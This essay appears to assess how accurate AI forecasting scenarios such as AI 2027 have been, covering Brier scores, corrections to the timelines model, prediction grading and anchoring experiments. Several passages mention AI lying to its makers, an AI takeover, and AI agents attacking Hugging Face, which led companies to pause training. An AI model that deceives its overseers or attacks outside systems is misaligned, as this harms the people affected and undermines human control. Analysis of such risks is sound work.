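A story can be coherent and still be false. Both endings of AI 2027 follow from roughly the same premises, and at most one of them can happen. Checking for coherence rules out stories that contradict themselves, but it can't show which of the remaining ones are likely.

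There is no accepted rule for scoring a narrative. For probabilities, tournament organisers often use the Brier score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses a version that adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

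This rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If they claim to be certain it will happen, their expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is worse.

Scenarios are hard to score for accuracy because the writer can't state probabilities within the story. A writer who thinks it 70 percent likely that researchers will catch an AI lying writes that they catch it. A judge must then either treat this as a claim of certainty, which makes the writer look overconfident, or guess the probability the writer had in mind. The judge also has to decide how many correct details make up for a wrong ending. The writer can solve much of this by publishing a probability for each main step, but then the judge is scoring a list of ordinary forecasts taken from the story.

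### An experiment in training forecasters

Mellers and colleagues ran one of the few controlled comparisons of scenario thinking with another approach. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into a forecasting tournament on world politics sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

The first year ran from September 2011 to April 2012. The team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups, which averaged 177 people. A third of the groups received no training, a third scenario training and a third probability training. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. The team also ran prediction markets, which it reported separately. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men.

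The scenario and probability lessons each took about 45 minutes. The scenario lesson taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent to mutually exclusive outcomes. The probability lesson taught them to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extend trends where that made sense, and watch for overconfidence.

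Eighty-five questions closed in time for scoring. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for forecasts made in the first week and in the last week of questions that stayed open at least a month.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44, then 0.31 | 0.41, then 0.29 | 0.40, then 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42, then 0.30 | 0.39, then 0.28 | 0.36, then 0.23 |
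| In teams | 0.42, then 0.22 | 0.36, then 0.24 | 0.35, then 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was better still. The evidence that probability training was better than scenario training is weaker, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 2.6 percent of the time if the two were equally good. For forecasts made in the last week, working in a team helped more than either kind of training, and teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams.

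For the second year, from June 2012 to April 2013, Mellers and colleagues kept only the most effective approaches and dropped scenario training, so they didn't test it again. They randomly moved the people who had received it into the groups with probability training or with no training. The untrained group therefore included some people who had already had scenario training, which should have hidden some of the benefit of probability training, but forecasters with probability training were still more accurate. The team also put the 60 best performers of the first year into elite teams. These were the original superforecasters, and their score in the last week of a question averaged 0.07.

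Nobody in this experiment wrote a scenario. The lesson encouraged people to consider many futures, while AI 2027 follows one at length, and the questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether writing a long story makes the writer more accurate about the next decade. Tetlock's separate experiments, in which experts imagined scenarios, provide more direct evidence about the dangers of doing so. But this experiment does show that people who want accurate short-term probabilities should probably learn about reference classes before they learn to imagine futures.

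Base rates can also fail badly in a single case. One question in September 2011 asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the usual frequency for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. They may still have been reasoning well, since events with a 20 percent chance do happen. Researchers could see that training helped because the project had 199 questions over two years, but superintelligence will arrive at most once.

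Tetlock's long-range study shows that some forecasting skill can last for decades. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so they are half what they would be on Mellers's scale. Experts on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that used the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance. On border changes, experts and non-experts did about equally well, averaging 0.097 and 0.092.

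Tetlock had only four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and he deliberately chose topics that change slowly. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for forecasts about topics such as which countries can manufacture advanced chips, but much less relevant to how quickly an AI could improve itself.

### The numbers behind AI 2027

One of AI 2027's research supplements forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman programmer. In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of that forecast. The AI Futures Project eventually answered point by point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

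The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman programmer. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a weight of 45 percent to a version in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI doing research, the time needed for endless doublings is then

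4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, and titotal objected that an AI starting with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite one on the same day. The AI Futures Project replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later.

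That is a good answer to the thought experiment, but the forecast still depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If each took 8 percent less, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45. Past data can't settle which curve is right, because the curves start out so close together. The horizon reaches four hours after 18 months under steady doubling and after 15.5 months in the accelerating version. After 45 months, the accelerating horizon is infinite, while the steady one is only 256 hours, or about six working weeks.

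The project's main argument for acceleration is conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can't reach in a finite time. So if such an AI ever arrives, growth must speed up at some point, though the argument doesn't establish when. Lifland's intuition put substantial acceleration at horizons of weeks to months, well beyond the 15 minutes at which the accelerating version began.

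The model also used a faulty formula for how much AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman programmer, it had AI making research about 3.1 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.9 times. Applied to earlier years, it implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI. Correcting the formula alone moved the median forecast date later by nine months. The forecasters hadn't tested the model against the past before publishing it.

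After further corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, this method's median date for a superhuman programmer under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

A graph on the AI 2027 website caused another dispute because it appeared to show the model's forecast but was a simplified curve made separately. The project's team apologised but maintained that the real model's curve would have made newly released AI systems look like stronger evidence for their view.

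titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. The project answered that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. Lifland used the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. They have to pay years of costs before earning anything back, so whether they enrol or not, they are acting on some assumption about when AI will be able to do the work. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply on LessWrong, praised titotal's technical work but thought he was too confident in the philosophical conclusion.

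titotal recommended plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty. The project agreed, and added that such plans have to work if general AI comes soon. They also have to work if it comes late, and it is much harder to find a plan that does both than to agree that one would be desirable.

The model forecasts the date of only one step in the story, so it can support only that part. Even after the corrections, a 30 percent chance of that step by the end of 2027 is enough to take the date seriously. But the model doesn't cover whether an AI would lie to its makers or whether China would steal the AI, which matter more to the ending. The year didn't come from the model either, since Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the project started. The story didn't change when the corrections moved the model's median by more than two years.

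For those other steps, the graphs and code provided no evidence and could only make the story seem more authoritative. titotal feared that casual readers would take them as a sign of rigorous science. The AI Futures Project replied that it had described the scenario only as "informed by" trends, exercises and expert feedback. It also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Neither side measured what readers believed. As a simple precaution, writers could mark each main step of a scenario with the kind of support it has, so that readers could see that the date is based on a model and the theft on an informed guess.

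The model has had more influence on the writers' later forecasts. In December 2025 they released a replacement, which put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model had. They say that better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate programming, changed their views more than new evidence did. At the time, Kokotajlo's intuition was still that events would roughly follow the sequence in AI 2027, a year or two late, but he wrote that his intuitions were probably wrong and that he was mostly going with the model.

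It is worrying that a forecast date can move by years because somebody rewrote the equations. But critics could find the errors only because the forecasters had published their code and method. An intuition that was off by two years for similar reasons would have been much harder to correct. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds evidence from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up work, so the forecast now depends less on METR's trend.

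### Letting other methods do the weighing

Convergence Analysis proposes that scenario writers identify questions that matter and forecasters then estimate which scenarios are more likely. This seems sensible, and applying it to the path in which a company rushes its safety testing shows how much it can achieve.

Step 2, in which managers cut testing from six weeks to one, makes a good tournament question. The organisers could ask whether any of the five largest AI companies will release a model after less than half its planned testing before the end of next year. Forecasters have past cases to count, and leaks or official reports might settle the answer. Step 3, in which the tests miss a flaw, is harder because the organisers could score the question only if somebody found the flaw later. Step 5, in which the AI takes over, would be easy to score, but by then nobody could use the result.

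Forecasters can estimate the likelihood of the early steps in many failure paths fairly well, but they can hardly do so for the late steps, where they have no past cases or feedback to learn from. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that adding more people and having them debate for months may not produce agreement.

Forecasters also answer only the questions they are given, so if these all come from the five-step path, nobody will estimate the chance that someone steals a model. Some questions should come from elsewhere, including from the forecasters themselves. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected 1.7 million words of its members' reasoning, which Murphy and colleagues used to study what people think would make AI progress fast or slow. A scenario writer could search this material for causes that no existing scenario includes.

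Writing scenarios can also inform estimates of how likely an event is. For example, a writer who repeatedly fails to describe a treaty that both governments would sign has some reason to think a treaty is less likely.

Forecasters can address the late steps by saying in advance how early results would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast both near-term progress on METR's time horizon and the arrival of general AI. Organisers could link the two by asking each panelist for two dates for general AI, one if the time horizon doubles within six months and one if doubling takes a year. Once METR published its next measurement, one date would no longer apply, and a panelist who didn't adopt the other would have to explain why.

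## How well published AI scenarios have matched events

By October 2026, most of the period covered by Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, had passed, as had the first eighteen months of AI 2027. Several people have compared the two scenarios with events, including their writers.

### Turning a story into claims

A grader first has to extract claims from the narrative. Step 2 of the path in which a company rushes its safety testing could count as one claim or as three: the rival's announcement, the cut in testing, and the link between them. If a real company cut its testing only to save money, the step would score zero if counted as one claim and one-third if counted as three.

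The grader can measure how far off a numerical prediction was. If the story says the managers will cut testing to one week and they cut it to two, it was off by a week. The grader can only mark a description, such as "The hype is building" from the 2021 story, as right, wrong or partly right. Neither kind of claim comes with a probability, so the grader can't use the Brier score.

The grader should also decide what counts as a match before looking at the events, especially how to treat predictions that come true late. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review six months after publication, found that no AI had beaten the story's August 2025 figure on a test of computer use until 3 October. A grader checking whether events happened on time would call this a miss, while one checking how fast AI is advancing would call it a near hit.

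A scenario's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple forecast, such as "nothing will change". According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in the scenario the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, so the scenario was off by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by only 2.5. But a forecast of no change would have missed the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $300 billion to $500 billion that year, so the comparison has to cover all the graded predictions.

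### The record of the 2021 story

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from Kokotajlo's account of 2022 to 2024.

| Year in the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

A little over half of the claims were completely right, which is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT existed. Its later predictions were less accurate, as one would expect. The evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors were mostly on hard questions.

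He was clearly right that by 2023, AI models would earn back their training costs within about a year. He was also right about the size of the largest training run in 2024, which he put at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For 2025, he predicted that making models bigger would fall out of favor and that companies would instead have them work longer before answering, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China, although Astral Codex Ten notes that they came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted.

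Kokotajlo's clear misses include his prediction that many new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also expected interest in chatbots to fade in 2024. His largest error was probably about politics. In the story, AI propaganda grows so much that by 2026 liberals and conservatives use separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", but added that outsiders can't easily measure how much propaganda there is.

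Graders can disagree even about a fairly simple claim. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The evaluation lists this among his three most impressive predictions, while Collier lists it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models.

The evaluator graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo at the time. An AI model, o3-mini, graded some of the same claims, and its scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. But it couldn't search the web and had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so its scores are a weak check on the evaluator's. The counts are a reasonable summary of the record, but a stricter grader could easily have given several claims lower scores.

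The evaluator's impression was that claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society. Someone searching a failure path for intervention points relies more on the claims about society, because most of those points depend on what managers, voters or officials do. A writer who is good at predicting training runs may be no better than anyone else at predicting how those people will act.

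### How fast events have followed AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of AI 2027 in February 2026. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, so by a simple calculation its valuation moved at about a third of the story's pace.

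They then combined the predictions into an overall pace of 58 to 66 percent, which they summarised as roughly 65 percent. The result depends on how they averaged. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gave 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They didn't want one subject to count for almost half, so they grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 53 percent to produce the 75 percent figure.

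The revenue prediction was one of the most accurate. It was $18 billion a year for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey had underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

One of the scenario's weakest predictions was for SWE-bench, where other forecasters also overestimated progress. They expected a top score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likewise found that survey forecasters had overshot on benchmarks.

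The story also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. This item scored 17 percent. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, the scenario's writers attributed the low score mainly to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The story's starting estimate was too high, which is a different error from predicting growth that was too fast.

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, received two grades. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model in which superhuman programmers arrive in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph they originally published. The higher grade is more useful for judging the model, but the lower one is fairer for judging the publication because readers saw the graph.

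Most of the descriptions were accurate. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and programmers adopted more specialised ones. Other descriptions were too easy to be strong evidence of forecasting skill. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that companies were already training their models to follow written principles in the way the story describes when they published it.

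Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the leading company's real lead at zero to two months, compared with three to nine for OpenBrain in the story. This error matters more than most of the correct predictions because it makes the story's situation look safer than the real one.

They also used the pace to revise their dates. In AI 2027, the rapid climb to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing both by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that events are following the same course as the scenario, only more slowly.

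A preliminary update in July 2026 put the pace at about 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Progress may have sped up, but the August figure isn't directly comparable with February's because the project had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It had also begun to grade the public and internal effects of AI on research separately. The range reflects different choices of measures and averages, so it isn't a margin of error.

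Their largest error by August was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but graders who replace a measure after seeing an unfavorable result will tend to improve their own scores. It is more honest to record the miss and use the better measure next time.

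### The story's 2026 and the real one

The AI Futures Project considers the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) similarly found that shopping agents had disappointed while coding agents had made enormous progress. It quoted the head of Anthropic's coding agent, who said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a figure of over 80 percent for May.

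*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent reader's record of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, reported in April that risks were arriving earlier than the capabilities supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. In the scenario, an AI does this in early 2027.

| In AI 2027 | In reality, by early October 2026 | Verdict |
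|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of programming in early 2026 | AI writes most of Anthropic's code, according to the company | On time |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this by August | Hasn't happened |
| OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | The AI Futures Project says OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet keep out AI agents | Too optimistic |
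| AI finds security flaws on a large scale in early 2027 | Mythos Preview did so by April 2026 | Right, but too late in the story |
| A leading company decides in late 2027 whether to stop using its best AI | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in summer and autumn 2026 | Partly right, but too late in the story |
| The United States and China make a deal over AI in 2028 or 2029 | They agreed to a dialogue in September 2026 | Partly right, but too late in the story |

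The pauses are hard to grade. OpenBrain has to decide whether to pause after researchers catch its AI lying, whereas OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

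As in the scenario, a leading company stopped work because of what its AI had done, but this happened a year earlier. The pauses don't match the scenario if the AI also had to be plotting against its makers.

The pauses also test the story's reasoning. In the story, OpenBrain finds it hard to stop because a competitor is only months behind. The real companies had competitors even closer behind them and stopped some of their work anyway. This is weak evidence that the story overstates the pressure of the race, since OpenBrain's AI was speeding up research fifty-fold and it therefore had far more to lose by stopping.

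The dialogue between the two governments, which Axios reported in September 2026, is much weaker than the deal in *AI 2027*, but it came sooner than a reader of the scenario would have expected. The Chinese project that intensifies the race in the story hadn't appeared. So far, the scenario has been much more accurate about programming than about relations with China. *How did Leo do* (2026) reviewed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast general AI by 2027 and an arms race with China. One commenter thought the essay had done well, except perhaps on the arms race.

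### A rival forecast

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt (2025) made about twenty predictions for the end of 2027 after deciding that AI 2027 was "way off". Lunt expected language models to plateau. Lunt considered them good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at the unconscious leaps that produce clever jokes and scientific breakthroughs.

The forecast still has almost fifteen months to run. One prediction, that "nothing particularly scary happens", has already failed on most readings, because AI agents attacked a real company's website. Another, that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau, also looks off track. The AI Futures Project's August update shows a broad index of AI ability still rising by about 15 points a year.

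Lunt did better on video games, predicting that AI would be able to beat a wide variety of games it hadn't played before. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one Anthropic model finished Pokémon Red in May and another finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. The two games are very similar, so the prediction is on track but has not yet come true.

Lunt's claim that AI won't "substantially" speed up software projects is too vague to grade. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thinks these figures are too low. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, though the AI Futures Project suspects that they overestimate. But Lunt also gave an example that anyone can check, predicting that developers won't be able to make a game of 2025 quality in one month by July 2027.

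Many of the remaining predictions are that something won't happen, such as AI running companies or Chinese spies stealing a model. A forecaster who always predicted no change would get most of these right. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list, because AI 2027 predicted faster progress than his own median forecast. If Lunt is right about most of it in December 2027, that will be strong evidence against the scenario's dates but very weak evidence against Lifland's forecast.

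The two sides disagree much more about when a superhuman programmer will arrive. When Kokotajlo asked for a date, Lunt said 2050 but called the answer "essentially worthless" because confidence in it was so low. Lunt's forecast is therefore easiest to grade on questions where the two sides mostly agree.

### What a good record is worth

The people who wrote AI 2027 have also graded it most thoroughly. They have been hard on themselves in some ways, publishing their spreadsheet and choosing an average that made them look worse, but they are more lenient elsewhere. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind America's. One copy of the August update puts the real gap at about seven months and another, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, puts it at about four, but both call the prediction "basically right". A rule set in advance, such as counting a prediction as right if it was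 within two months, would have shown whether they were being generous.

Writers can also take credit for predictions that aren't in the scenario. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that AI 2027 had predicted "something like the fight over Fable" (Fable is an Anthropic model). His footnote cites his own April 2025 blog post about lessons he drew from the scenario, which said that AI would first frighten people through hacking and that governments would come under intense pressure to step in. That was a good prediction, but "something like" is loose enough to cover many different events.

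In April, the independent tracker listed 27 of the 53 predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were either not yet testable or just beginning to show. The scenario is therefore right about half the time counting all 53 predictions, or 87 percent of the time counting only those with a firm verdict. The tracker's author uses AI agents to gather the evidence and approves each change by hand, but also checks the results against the AI Futures Project's own grades where possible, which makes the tracker less independent than it looks.

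Successful forecasts also attract more attention than failed ones. Suppose a hundred people each publish a story about the next five years, and each has a 5 percent chance of matching events by luck. The chance that at least one will match is then 99 percent, and readers will probably remember that one. *2025 in AI predictions* includes some of the forgotten forecasts. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of that year.

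Few people have written scenarios as detailed as Kokotajlo's, so his success is hard to dismiss as one lucky guess among many. The contest for alternatives to AI 2027 drew only about 15 entries. But having so few scenarios to compare also makes it hard to judge how good his record is. He told jasmi.news that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate story in 2021 but were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If so, his success is stronger evidence that well-informed people could foresee a lot than that he has a special talent.

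AI 2027's results so far are better evidence of forecasting skill than the 2021 story's, because AI 2027 was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. People singled out the 2021 story partly because it had turned out well. Events have so far moved at somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the speed AI 2027 predicted.

Early matches are much weaker evidence about how a scenario ends. Suppose someone gives a scenario a 10 percent chance of being broadly right, and their alternative is that AI masters programming and then stalls for decades. If capable programming agents by early 2026 had an 80 percent chance under the scenario and a 60 percent chance under the alternative, their arrival should raise the scenario's probability only to about 13 percent. If they had just a 20 percent chance under the alternative, the scenario's probability should rise to about 31 percent, because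 their arrival would be stronger evidence against the alternative.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his earlier success should count for something, "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 story covered the change from programs that predict text to agents that act. AI 2027 covers fewer years but more changes in technology, including AI that keeps learning while it works and AI that rapidly improves itself. In AI 2027, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The scenario's forecasting model predicts that AI will by then complete programming tasks that take people about three weeks. Lifland and Kokotajlo will check both figures, but they doubt that the figures will show whether the rapid climb to superintelligence will begin in 2027.

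## What experiments show about anchoring on a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which writes the best-known AI scenarios, calls anchoring too much on a scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing one. Even a writer's best guess may be unlikely, so a policy designed around it could fail if events go differently. Writers may also overestimate the probability of their own story because they have worked it out in detail and can picture it more easily than other stories. The group attributes this to the simulation heuristic.

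Psychologists have tested most parts of this warning, but in experiments about elections, marbles and seaports rather than AI. They have strong evidence that an irrelevant number can shift an estimate. They have much less evidence that a story changes which measures people support, and that effect matters most when someone searches a failure path for places to intervene.

### A wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman described the classic experiment on anchoring in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, who had to say whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the number 10, and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

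People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest. Someone who takes a date from a scenario and adds some time for delays could also adjust too little.

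An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which the paper also describes, is closer to the problem of judging a failure path. People could bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48 percent. Other people chose between the same even bet and a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. Most chose the even bet, although the other bet had a 52 percent chance of winning.

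Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little. A failure path resembles the seven draws in a row, since every step has to happen. The overall risk is more like the bet on at least one red marble, since any of several routes could lead to catastrophe. If people judge AI risk the way they judged the marbles, they will overestimate how likely a single story is and underestimate the overall risk.

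Anchoring has also held up in large replications. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found strong effects on all four. But their anchors were informative. For example, they told some people that the distance from San Francisco to New York was longer than 1,500 miles and others that it was shorter than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, so someone who doesn't know the distance can reasonably use them as hints.

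The year in the title of AI 2027 is more like those hints than like the wheel, because it came from people who had studied the question for years. A reader who moves their own estimate towards 2027 may be learning from them. The shift is harder to defend if the reader has read that the writers' median dates were later but still relies on the title.

### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen.

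The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in both cases. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the two together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the paper that made the conjunction fallacy famous, reported these results.

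Each person in Istanbul answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for relations to break down, while the first group had to think of one themselves. Most readers of a scenario are like the second group, because they see the detailed story and aren't asked about the outcome alone. The result also suggests that professional experience with scenarios doesn't protect people from the effect. But both estimates were below half a percent, so the experiment doesn't show that detail can make a remote possibility seem probable.

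The wording of the question greatly affects people's answers. In another problem from the 1983 paper, 65 percent of students estimated that the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had a heart attack at all. When students were asked how many men out of a hundred fitted each description, only 25 percent made this mistake. Counting people probably made it obvious that the first group was part of the second. Readers of AI scenarios have no actual cases to count, but they could try to imagine a hundred possible futures and ask how many contain the whole story.

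### Imagining Carter, imagining Ford

The AI Futures Project's footnote is about imagination. Carroll (1978) tested its influence directly in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

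In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Scenario writers want readers to believe a story because of its causes, so this result is awkward for them. Marcus complained that the AI systems in AI 2027 appear without any means of building them. If Carroll is right, readers who picture those systems vividly may find them more believable anyway. But each experiment had fewer than a hundred students, so he could easily have missed a modest effect from explaining.

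Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, had students imagine catching an invented illness. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, imagining them made the illness seem more likely. When they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made it seem less likely. This may matter for AI risk because an AI takeover is hard to picture. In 2021, Kokotajlo found a takeover so difficult to write that he stopped his scenario before reaching it. A skilled storyteller might therefore raise readers' estimates by making a takeover easy to picture, while a reader who tried to imagine one without help might become less worried.

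Later experiments found that imagining events in one's own life also makes them seem more likely, and that repetition strengthens the effect. Scenario writers therefore have more reason to worry about it than their readers do. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked through their scenario repeatedly, in drafts and in games, while a reader may read it only once.

The writers' published forecasts offer rough evidence of whether working on the story anchored them. Between the first draft and publication, Lifland's median date for general AI moved seven years closer to the story's date, while Kokotajlo's moved a year away from it. Lifland may have anchored on the story, but he may also have been reacting to real progress in AI or to his colleagues' arguments. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar forecasters who hadn't worked on a scenario.

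Imagination may also explain anchoring in the wider sense, in which one story crowds out thoughts of other dangers. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2023) examines how people form beliefs about risks they have little or no experience of. In a 2020 survey about Covid, people who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were also more pessimistic about the disease. Bordalo and colleagues explain such beliefs with a model of memory in which different experiences compete to come to mind when someone thinks about an event.

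Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so a story or a film may be one of the few things that come to mind when people judge the risk. On this model, a memorable scenario could make the danger it describes feel likely and make other dangers harder to think of. That would support Wei Dai's worry that readers of a vivid story take its danger for the main one. But this argument applies a model of people's experiences to a story they have read, and the respondents were living through the pandemic they were asked to judge.

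### Why experts' probabilities added up to 158 percent

Philip Tetlock had political experts take part in a scenario exercise, which he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually make better forecasts.

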